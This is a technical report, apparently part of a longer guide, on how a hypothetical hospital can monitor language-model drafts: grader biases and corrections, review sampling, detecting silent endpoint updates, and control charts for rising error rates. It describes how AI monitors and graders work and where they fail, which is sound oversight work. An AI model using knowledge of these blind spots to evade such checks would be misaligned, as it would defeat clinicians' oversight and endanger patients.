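Language models used as graders have known biases. They can favour long answers, a particular style, text by models from their own family or, when comparing two answers, whichever comes first. A hospital's grader might therefore pass a long, fluent draft that contains a wrong dose. A grader may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the draft. For example, if both receive the same incomplete notes, the grader cannot detect that a blood result is missing.

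The overall rate of agreement with experts can hide these weaknesses when errors are rare. A program that passed every draft without reading it would agree with the hospital's reviewers 98% of the time, because 98% of drafts are sound, but its kappa would be zero. Sensitivity (the share of seriously flawed drafts that the grader flags) and specificity (the share of sound drafts that it passes) are more informative. This program would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

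Suppose the hospital's grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96. Both sound respectable. For every 10,000 drafts, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 392 | 9,408 | 9,800 |
| Total | 552 | 9,448 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 5.5% of drafts, although only 2% are seriously flawed, and 71% of its flags are false alarms. A hospital that treated the flag rate as the error rate would estimate almost three times as many seriously flawed drafts as there are.

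### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the hospital knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. Let *r* be the true error rate, *f* the flagged rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flags consist of the flawed drafts that the grader catches and the sound ones that it wrongly flags:

$$f = r\,Se + (1-r)(1-Sp) = r\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

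Subtracting 1 − *Sp* from both sides and dividing by *Se* + *Sp* − 1 gives

$$r = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the hospital's case, the result is (0.0552 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.0152 ÷ 0.76, or 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models that grade other models. In the paper's simulations, the 95% intervals around uncorrected scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

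The correction is accurate only if the figures for the grader's sensitivity and specificity are accurate. Suppose the grader's specificity falls from 0.96 to 0.94, perhaps because its provider has updated it, and nobody at the hospital notices. The true error rate is still 2%, but the grader now flags 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.06, or about 7.5% of drafts. The hospital puts 7.5% into the formula with the old specificity and gets an estimated error rate of 4.6%. It would then investigate a drafting model that had not become any worse.

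A change in the other direction is more dangerous because it can hide a real decline in accuracy. If the true error rate doubled to 4% while the grader's specificity rose to 0.98, the formula with the old figures would give 1.5%, and the hospital would think its drafts had improved.

Specificity matters much more than sensitivity here, again because sound drafts vastly outnumber flawed ones. A drop of one percentage point in specificity moves the hospital's estimate by about 1.3 points, more than half the true rate. A drop in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 would lower the estimate only from 2.0% to 1.7%.

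The grader's figures can also become wrong if the drafting model changes and the grader does not. Lee and colleagues assume that a grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across sets of answers, even if the share of correct answers differs. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this assumption can be badly wrong. Two graders judged answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from a standard test. Fiedler measured each grader's quality by the denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one.

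| Grader | Subject | Quality on Gemma 3's answers | Quality on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Both graders judged Gemma 3's biology answers much less accurately than Qwen 2.5's. Bias towards the grader's own model family cannot fully explain this, because Mistral Large comes from a different company and showed the same pattern. When Fiedler used one set of grader figures to correct both models' scores, one comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. These graders are weaker than the best now available, but the same problem could affect any grader. If a provider replaces the hospital's drafting model, the grader's earlier sensitivity and specificity may not apply to the new drafts.

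The hospital can recheck its grader with the drafts that clinicians already review. In four weeks, clinicians find about 392 sound drafts and about eight flawed ones. A grader with a specificity of 0.96 would wrongly flag about 16 of the sound drafts, and one with a specificity of 0.94 about 24. Such counts often vary by four or five by chance, so one month's count might give reason to suspect a drop in specificity, but confirming it would take several months. Sensitivity is harder to check because there are so few flawed drafts. The hospital could add flawed drafts from earlier audits, but only if the current model makes similar mistakes.

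When errors are rare, counting the errors that human reviewers find often gives a more precise estimate than correcting the grader's results with the formula. If the hospital uses its 400 reviews to measure the grader's accuracy and then corrects the flagged rate for all 10,000 drafts, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The reviewers' count of 8 errors in 400 drafts gives a rate of 2%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity.

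Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader estimates the error rate more precisely than the same number of human reviews. The grader's advantage is greatest when about half the answers are wrong. By their formula, when only 2% are wrong, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 98% on both to beat human review. They tested seven graders on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was good enough to beat human review at any error rate, although the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On an easier set of questions, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

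### Combining the grader with the reviewers

Prediction-powered inference uses the grader for what it does cheaply, which is judging every draft, and uses people to measure how far its average is off. The grader judges all *N* drafts and clinicians review a random *n* of them. Let *g* be 1 for a draft that the grader flags and 0 otherwise, and let *h* be 1 for a draft in which the reviewers find a serious error. The estimated error rate is

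$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - g_j)$$

The grader flags 5.5% of the hospital's 10,000 drafts. Suppose that among the 400 reviewed drafts it flags 22 and the clinicians find 8 seriously flawed. The average difference is (8 − 22) ÷ 400, or −3.5%, so the estimated rate of seriously flawed drafts is 5.5% − 3.5% = 2%.

This method doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity falls to 0.94, the grader flags more drafts in both the whole month and the reviewed sample, and the two increases cancel out on average. But the reviewed drafts must be a random sample of the same month's work. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the reviewed cases come from a period with a different error rate, so the hospital can't reuse last year's reviews.

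When errors are rare, the combined estimate is more precise than the reviewers' count alone only if the grader and the reviewers disagree about fewer drafts than contain serious errors. The hospital's grader misses serious errors in 0.4% of all drafts and raises false alarms on 3.9%, so it disagrees with the reviewers on 4.3%, but only 2% of drafts contain serious errors. Adding the grader therefore makes the estimate less precise. If the grader's specificity were 0.995 instead of 0.96, adding it would cut the standard error by about 30%, roughly as much as another 400 reviews would.

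The same grader can be more useful for common errors. Suppose half the drafts contain a minor omission, and the grader detects these with the same sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.96. With the grader, the standard error from 400 reviews would fall from 2.5 percentage points to about 1.8.

Fiedler favours a refined version of the method, called PPI++, that gives the grader only as much influence as it deserves. It starts from the reviewers' rate and adjusts it:

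$$\hat r = \bar h_{\text{reviewed}} + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{all}} - \bar g_{\text{reviewed}})$$

The bars stand for averages. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value depends on how closely the grader's flags match the reviewers' verdicts, and for the hospital it is about 0.27. Suppose the grader flagged 6.5% of the reviewed drafts but 5.5% of all drafts. The reviewed batch was probably slightly worse than usual, so the method lowers the reviewers' figure of 2% by 0.27 percentage points, to about 1.7%. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, even with poor graders. However, a hospital has to estimate λ from its own reviews, and eight flawed drafts provide little evidence for that estimate.

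The grader can also help to choose which drafts people review. Instead of drawing 400 drafts from the whole month, the hospital could draw 200 from those that the grader flagged and 200 from those that it passed. Reviewers might find 58 seriously flawed drafts in the flagged group and 1 in the other. Scaling each rate up to the size of its group gives

$$\frac{58}{200} \times 552 + \frac{1}{200} \times 9{,}448 \approx 207 \text{ drafts, or } 2.1\%$$

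This is stratified sampling with the grader's verdict as the dividing line. People still make every judgment that counts towards the rate, so a biased grader makes the estimate less precise but does not make it wrong on average. For the hypothetical grader, it is the most precise of these ways to use 400 reviews:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Flagged rate, corrected with the grader's measured sensitivity and specificity | 1.4 points |
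| Original prediction-powered estimate | 1.0 points |
| Reviewers' count alone | 0.7 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.6 points |
| 200 flagged and 200 passed drafts reviewed | 0.5 points |

Reviewers should not know which group a draft came from, or they may look harder for errors in the flagged ones. The method is weakest for the group that the grader passed. Reviewers will find about one flawed draft there in a typical month, and each one they find or miss moves the estimate by about 47 drafts. Even if they find no serious flaws in a sample of 200, by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the group, or about 140 drafts, could still be seriously flawed.

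## Detecting that the model behind an endpoint has changed

The hypothetical hospital can combine sixteen weeks of audits into one error rate only if the same model wrote all the drafts, and it cannot rely on the provider's assurance that it did. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer model names with dates or other version labels, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that an endpoint serves the model described in the company's published safety tests. DeepSeek kept the endpoint name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while documenting ten releases behind it.

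Change detection tests whether an endpoint still serves the same model, not whether its answers are better or worse. Resending the same patient notes and checking for an identical draft would cause constant false alarms, because the output is non-deterministic. In *MarginGate* (2026), changing only the batch size altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of the tokens from five open models. Even at a rate of 0.5%, a 500-token draft has about a 92% chance of differing in at least one token.

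A tester therefore has to compare collections of outputs. If *P* is the distribution of outputs when the hospital approved the model, and *Q* is the distribution now for the same prompts and settings, the test chooses between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: P = Q \qquad\qquad H_1: P \neq Q$$

The tester calculates how far apart the two samples are, and then the p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. A p-value below a chosen threshold, such as 5%, raises an alarm. The threshold has to suit the schedule, because a test that runs every hour with a 5% threshold would raise about 438 false alarms a year. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change.

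### What the tester can see

| Access | What the tester compares |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The endpoint's outputs with those of the tester's own copy of the model |
| Log probabilities | The probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens |
| Text only | The words that come back |

If a company hosts a model whose parameters are public, a tester can run the same model and compare its output with the host's. According to *DiFR* (2025), a single rerun should match exactly if the tester can reproduce the host's hardware and software, and that software removes the effects of batching. Otherwise the comparison has to allow for harmless numerical differences. Abraham and Bucknall found a simpler safeguard at Replicate, a hosting company. It labels each model version with a content hash, a code computed from the version's files, which a customer can record at approval and check later. No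 other company they studied offers this.

Most deployers of commercial models see only text, and some also see log probabilities.

### Comparing whole responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. The reference sample can come from published parameters or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. In their main experiments the test works like this:

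1. Choose 25 prompts. They used fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten responses per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, for the reference sample, and the same number from the endpoint now.
3. Take pairs of responses to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Compare the agreement within each sample with the agreement between the two samples.

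If *K* stands for the average number of matching positions, the distance between the samples is

$$D = K_{PP} + K_{QQ} - 2K_{PQ}$$

Suppose two responses from the same period match in 20 of 50 positions on average, but responses from different periods match in only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about 20 and the distance would be close to zero.

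A permutation test can show whether a distance of 12 is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, repeating the split and calculation perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance of at least 12.

With a 5% threshold, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 produced different outputs from the models Meta had published. Some differed from the original more than a different model would have.

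*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported less encouraging results. The test's detection rate for quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. Running the same model on different software could also produce a large distance.

### Tracking log probabilities

A log probability is more informative than a word. If an update lowers the probability of "moderate" from 63.7% to 63.0%, a tester who sees only words would need tens of thousands of answers to notice, but one who sees the probabilities might need only a few. The difficulty is that log probabilities also fluctuate when nothing has changed. Chauvin and colleagues deal with this by averaging, in a method called log probability tracking:

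1. Send the endpoint the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and repeat this several times (ten in their experiments).
2. Record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, of which endpoints return between 5 and 20. If a token is missing from one response, give it the lowest value in that response.
3. Average each token's log probability over the repeats.
4. Do the same at a later date, and calculate the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
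5. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

If *ā*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in each period, and *m* is the number of different tokens, the measure is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.60 and −2.40 at approval and −0.62, −1.45 and −2.37 a month later. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so *S* is 0.10. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits of the responses give an *S* of 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.003.

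Further training or quantization usually alters nearly all of a model's parameters, so it also affects responses to unrelated prompts. This is why a prompt containing only the letter "x" can reveal a change in how a model writes about heart valves. In the experiments, longer prompts were barely better at detecting changes.

### Watching for a tie to break

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that came close to this sensitivity using text alone. The method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), looks for prompts on which two or more possible first tokens tie for the highest score.

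The softmax formula explains why ties are useful. If two tokens lead all the others and their scores differ by *d*, the probability of the higher-scoring one at temperature *T* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

A low temperature magnifies *d*. Suppose an update raises one token's score by only 0.02 relative to the other's. The table shows that token's probability before and after the update, first when the two scores are tied and then when they are 1.15 apart, as for "moderate" and "severe" in the valve example (ignoring other words).

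| Temperature | Tied tokens | Tokens 1.15 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 76.0% → 76.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 55.0% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, a tester would need more than 100,000 answers from each period to detect the change reliably, even if two words were equally likely before it. At 0.001, the endpoint goes from giving each word half the time to giving the same word every time, so a few answers are enough. If one word was already much more likely than the other, a low temperature hides the change completely, because the endpoint gives that word both before and after.

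Exact ties should almost never occur in theory. In practice they are common because of rounding and numerical noise. The noise that defeats a simple comparison of drafts therefore helps B3IT, which works in three stages:

1. Send many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest available temperature. Keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Choose five of these prompts and record 50 answers to each as the reference.
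3. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the share of each token with the reference.

If two tokens are tied, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time by chance. This would happen on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000, so unanimous answers on all five strongly suggest that the model has changed.

### Results on known changes

To compare methods for detecting changes, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of open models with known changes of different sizes. They trained each model further on as few as one example, added random noise to its parameters or removed some of them, which gave 58 variants of each model. A method's score is roughly the chance that it rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged copy. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

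The log probability tracking study used five models and the B3IT study used nine, and they tested different ranges of changes, so scores are comparable only within each study. The costs are for testing one endpoint hourly for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Study | Method | Score | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Five models | Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
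| Five models | Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Nine models | Model equality testing at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 |
| Nine models | B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Model equality testing does worse here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments because many of the changes in TinyChange are much smaller than quantization or watermarking. The test reliably detected the removal of parameters only when about half were gone, while log probability tracking detected the loss of about one in 1,000. B3IT scored 0.87 even on models that had received a single step of further training.

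None of the methods in the first study reliably detected small amounts of LoRA training, a low-compute technique that adjusts a model through a small set of added parameters and changes it far less than full fine-tuning does. The models in both studies had at most 9 billion parameters, so the scores may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies sell.

### Suspected changes on commercial endpoints

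Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's averages with the previous day's and counted a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. This rule keeps false alarms rare but misses small changes.

The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 35% chance of changing at least once in 26 weeks. Rates ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Those 19 endpoints were observed for only 6.9 years combined, so by the rule of three, OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as 0.43 a year.

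All but three of the changes affected models with published parameters, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and new hardware or software, rather than a new model, may have caused some of them.

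The B3IT study watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. A customer who kept using the old name and did not read the changelog would have received the new model's answers without knowing it. Eight changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days is equivalent to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but this rate is not directly comparable with the other study's because the two studies watched different endpoints and counted changes differently.

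A model with the same name can also behave differently at different providers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models strongly favor certain answers, and these differ from model to model. One version of Qwen answered 42 every time. Of 34 pairs of providers that served the same named model, ten gave answers that differed as much as those of some pairs of unrelated models. Bruckner notes that the causes may be innocent, such as quantization that the developer allows. A hospital that moves to another provider should still treat the model as new, even under the same name.

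### Where the tests don't work

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. B3IT needs only text, but it found tied prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints its developers searched. It also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token the model generates is part of that hidden text.

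A bigger obstacle for B3IT is that many recent models no longer let customers set the temperature. According to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, that model ignores the setting, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message from a model that accepts only a temperature of 1. At that temperature, a tie barely magnifies a change in the model.

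A test from October 2026 avoids the problem by collecting more answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model five questions with a limited choice of answers, such as letters, numbers or colours, 50 times each. They then compare the results with 1,000 stored answers to each question. In trials with 16 models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, the test almost always detected when one model had replaced another. For the four models they studied most closely, it was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048. At those prices, a hospital could run it weekly for at most about $2.50 a year. However, the trials replaced one model with another, which is easier to detect than a small update to the same model.

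The test can also raise an alarm when the model has not changed. When Miao and colleagues made large changes to GPT-6 Sol's instructions, such as giving it a persona or a long irrelevant context, every audit raised an alarm. Minor changes to Claude Sonnet 5.5's settings raised alarms in up to 31% of audits. A hospital would want to know about some of these changes, since a new system prompt could affect its drafts, but it cannot determine from the test which kind of change has occurred.

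All these methods will usually miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a tester who sent one request an hour would have had about an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once in a day. Tests that check only the first token can also miss a change that shortens answers without changing how they begin.

A contract may also restrict these tests. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study restrict benchmarking, either directly or through bans on competitive use that might cover it. A hospital should get written permission for its tests. If it uses the model only through a vendor's application, it may have to ask the vendor to run them.

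### What to do after an alarm

The effect of a change on patients is hard to predict from its size. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy on programming problems. A large change may affect only style or improve the model, while a small one could alter how the model writes doses.

After an alarm, the hospital should therefore rerun its accuracy tests through the whole application, using the same definition of a serious error as before. It should first repeat the detection test with fresh answers, in case the alarm was due to chance, and ask the provider and the vendor what they have changed.

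In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) recommends grouping such tests by type of risk and accepting an update only if it passes every group. In a preliminary trial with several model versions, tests of specific risks revealed declines that overall scores had hidden. The hospital might have separate groups for medicines, allergies and missing test results, so that it would reject an update that wrote better but got more doses wrong.

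When an update is unannounced, the new model is already writing drafts before the hospital can test it. Until the test results are in, the hospital can return to a pinned version if the provider still offers one, ask doctors to check every draft against the record, or stop using the tool for complicated stays.

The hospital also has to record new reference answers and start a new audit count from the date of the change.

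## Detecting a fall in accuracy over time

Tests that detect a change in the model cannot show whether its drafts are worse, so the hypothetical hospital also has to track the drafts' error rate and decide in advance what result will make it act. If it reacts to every bad week, its staff will spend their time investigating chance variation, but if it waits until it is certain, the model may write hundreds of extra flawed drafts.

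### Three streams of evidence

| Stream | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference question set, rerun every week | Changes in how the application handles identical cases | New kinds of patients, new medical facts, questions the model has learned |
| Weekly audit sample | The rate of serious errors in real use | Rare faults, and errors that come to light later |
| Complaints, staff corrections and shifts in the inputs | Sudden changes anywhere in the 10,000 monthly drafts | Errors that nobody notices |

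A reference question set is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The hospital's set might contain 200 old patient records, each with a list of facts that the summary must include. Since the records never change, a lower score cannot be due to sicker patients. Many of the records should be difficult, because if the model failed on only 2% of the set and its error rate then doubled, it would fail on eight records instead of four, which could easily be chance.

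These questions and their answers may end up in a later model's training data if the provider trains on text that customers send, or if the hospital publishes them. The model's score would then stay high even if it made more errors with new patients. A contract can forbid the provider to train on the hospital's data. The hospital can also add a few new records to the test every month. If the model does much better on the old records than on new ones of similar difficulty, it may have memorised the old ones.

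The audit sample avoids this problem because it consists of new drafts for real patients, but some of its labels arrive late. Suppose reviewers find 70% of serious errors within a week, and the rest emerge only when patients return to hospital. A true error rate of 2% would at first look like 1.4%, so recent weeks would seem better than older ones even if accuracy had not changed. The hospital should compare error rates measured the same length of time after each week, or count only the errors that reviewers found within the first week.

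Indirect signals are quick and easy to collect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists several for clinical settings, including clusters of cases in which clinicians override the system, reports of near misses, and the time staff spend on each output. Shifts in the inputs, such as longer notes or more complicated hospital stays, can give a warning before anyone has found an error.

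Staff corrections are hard to interpret, however, because they depend on how carefully people check. Doctors who correct 60% of 200 flawed drafts make 120 corrections, and they would still make 120 if the number of flawed drafts doubled to 400 but they were busier and caught only 30%. Surveys have a similar weakness. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

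### Control charts and the cumulative sum

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a limit that the measurement should rarely cross by chance. Manufacturers developed these charts to monitor production. They are now common in healthcare, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that language models in use need the same kind of monitoring.

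The simplest chart would plot the number of serious errors in each week's 100 reviews. The hospital expects two, and could sound an alarm at seven. At an error rate of 2%, seven or more errors would occur by chance about once in 246 weeks. But if the error rate doubled to 4%, a week would have only an 11% chance of reaching seven, and the hospital would wait more than nine weeks on average for an alarm. The chart is slow because it uses only one week's errors at a time. Four errors in each of five successive weeks are strong evidence of a rise, even though four in a single week mean little.

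A cumulative-sum chart, based on the statistician E. S. Page's 1954 work, adds up this evidence. Hospitals already use it for related purposes. *CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues, 2022) presents a version for monitoring medical procedures and applies it to data from the Dutch register of joint replacements.

To watch for a rise from 2% to 4%, the hospital asks of each reviewed draft how much likelier the result would be at 4% than at 2%. A serious error is twice as likely, and a sound draft slightly less likely. The logarithms of these ratios are the points that each review adds to the sum *S*:

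$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad x_t = \begin{cases}\ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 & \text{for a serious error}\\ \ln(0.96/0.98) = -0.021 & \text{for a sound draft}\end{cases}$$

The sum never drops below zero, so a long good period cannot hide a later decline by offsetting it. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches 4. The table shows an invented example in which the error rate rises after the first week. It updates the sum only once a week to keep the arithmetic short.

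| Week | Serious errors in 100 reviews | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 5 | +1.51 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 3 | +0.08 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 5 | +1.51 | 3.89 |
| 6 | 4 | +0.79 | 4.68 (alarm) |

No single week in this example would have triggered the simple chart.

### How long an alarm takes

At an error rate of 4%, the sum rises by an average of 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or 0.00793, per review. At 2% it falls by an average of 0.00635, apart from the floor at zero. If the sum starts at zero and the threshold is *h*, a standard approximation for the average number of reviews before an alarm is

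$$N_{4\%} \approx \frac{h + e^{-h} - 1}{0.00793}, \qquad N_{2\%} \approx \frac{e^{h} - h - 1}{0.00635}$$

With a threshold of 4, the formula gives about 380 reviews to detect a real doubling of the error rate and 7,800 between false alarms. Both figures are somewhat low because the formula assumes that the sum stops exactly at the threshold, but each error adds 0.693, so the sum usually overshoots. Allowing for this, at 100 reviews a week the hospital would need about 4.3 weeks to detect a doubling and would have a false alarm about once in two years. Since the hospital sees its results at the end of each week, the real delay is four to five weeks.

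During those weeks the model would write about 92 seriously flawed drafts a week, twice the usual number, or nearly 400 before the alarm. The hospital could find out sooner by lowering the threshold, which would cause more false alarms, or by paying for more reviews.

| Chart | Reviews a week | Average weeks to detect a doubling | Average weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly count, alarm at 6 errors | 100 | 4.7 | 65 |
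| Weekly count, alarm at 7 errors | 100 | 9.4 | 246 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 3 | 100 | 3.0 | 34 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 4 | 100 | 4.3 | 102 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 5 | 100 | 5.6 | 291 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 4 | 200 | 2.1 | 51 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 5 | 200 | 2.8 | 146 |

Doubling the reviews and raising the threshold to 5 improves both figures. If each review takes 15 minutes, the extra 100 reviews add 25 hours a week to clinicians' work.

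The chart is much slower to detect smaller changes. It takes about eleven weeks on average to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, because the sum climbs steadily only if the error rate is above about 2.9%. Late labels can therefore seriously delay the detection of larger rises. If reviewers find only 70% of serious errors at first, a doubling from 2% to 4% looks like a rise to 2.8%, which is just too low for the sum to climb steadily.

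The starting rate is also uncertain, since the hospital's 400 reviews only narrowed it to between about 1.0% and 3.9%. If the true rate had been 3% from the start, the chart would sound an alarm after about eleven weeks even though nothing had changed. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a cumulative-sum chart for clinical software that handles this uncertainty by repeatedly re-estimating the original performance from past data.

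### Checking every week without crying wolf

Running an ordinary significance test on each week's results, as many people would, causes too many false alarms. A test with a 5% threshold would sound an alarm at five or more errors in 100 reviews, which happens by chance in about 5% of weeks when the true error rate is 2%. Over a year of 52 tests, the hospital has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm and should expect two or three. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) repeatedly tested models whose accuracy was constant, and found that uncorrected tests gave false alarms far more often than the intended 5%, while cumulative-sum methods stayed close to it.

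Always-valid tests, also called anytime-valid tests, allow someone to look at the results as often as they like. They work like a series of fair bets. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1, doubles it for each seriously flawed draft and multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 for each sound one. If the true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.96}{0.98} = 1$$

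so the stake does not grow on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check after every review, for years, with no more than a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm. If the error rate doubles, the stake tends to grow.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared how well the two approaches detect changes in an automated grader, using simulated streams of answers. In the main dataset, an ordinary test repeated on a moving window gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing changed, compared with 3% for an always-valid test. The always-valid test detected 97% of the real and simulated changes to the grader.

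The guarantee makes the test slow to detect a fall in accuracy that follows a long good period. The logarithm of the stake is the cumulative sum without its floor at zero, so it falls during good periods. After 26 good weeks it would average about −16.5, and the test would then take roughly another 25 weeks to detect a doubling. The hospital could start a new test each quarter and require the stake to reach 80, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in a year below 5%. An always-valid test is therefore most useful for a question with a clear starting date, such as whether last Monday's update made the drafts worse. A cumulative-sum chart is better for indefinite monitoring, if the hospital can accept an occasional false alarm.

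### Failures that averages hide

Suppose 2% of the hospital's patients, or 200 a month, go home on a blood-thinning drug. An update raises the rate of serious errors in the drafts for these patients from 2% to 20%, so 40 are flawed each month instead of four. The hospital's overall error rate rises only from 2% to 2.36%. At 2.36%, the sum on the hospital's chart still tends to fall, and the weekly audit includes only about two of these patients.

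A separate chart for this group could find the problem quickly. A chart designed to detect a rise from 2% to 20% needs about 13 reviews on average, which takes less than a week if clinicians review 20 of these drafts a week. Li found a similar effect when quality declined on a single topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the decline, but one that pooled all the topics never did, even when a stronger grader checked 30% of the answers.

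Every extra chart adds false alarms. Ten charts that each gave a false alarm every two years would together give one about every ten weeks. Li proposes raising the threshold in proportion to the number of groups, but this makes each chart slower to detect a real fall in accuracy. The hospital should therefore choose a few groups in advance, such as patients on high-risk medicines, rather than search through hundreds until one looks bad.

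### An outside monitor: chatbots and voting rules

People other than deployers can also repeat tests. Metaxa and Engler argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that policymakers and the public need continuing monitoring to understand how AI affects politics. Before the US elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned repeated tests of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took their questions from popular Google searches. The nonprofit's founder, Page Gardner, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that they had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

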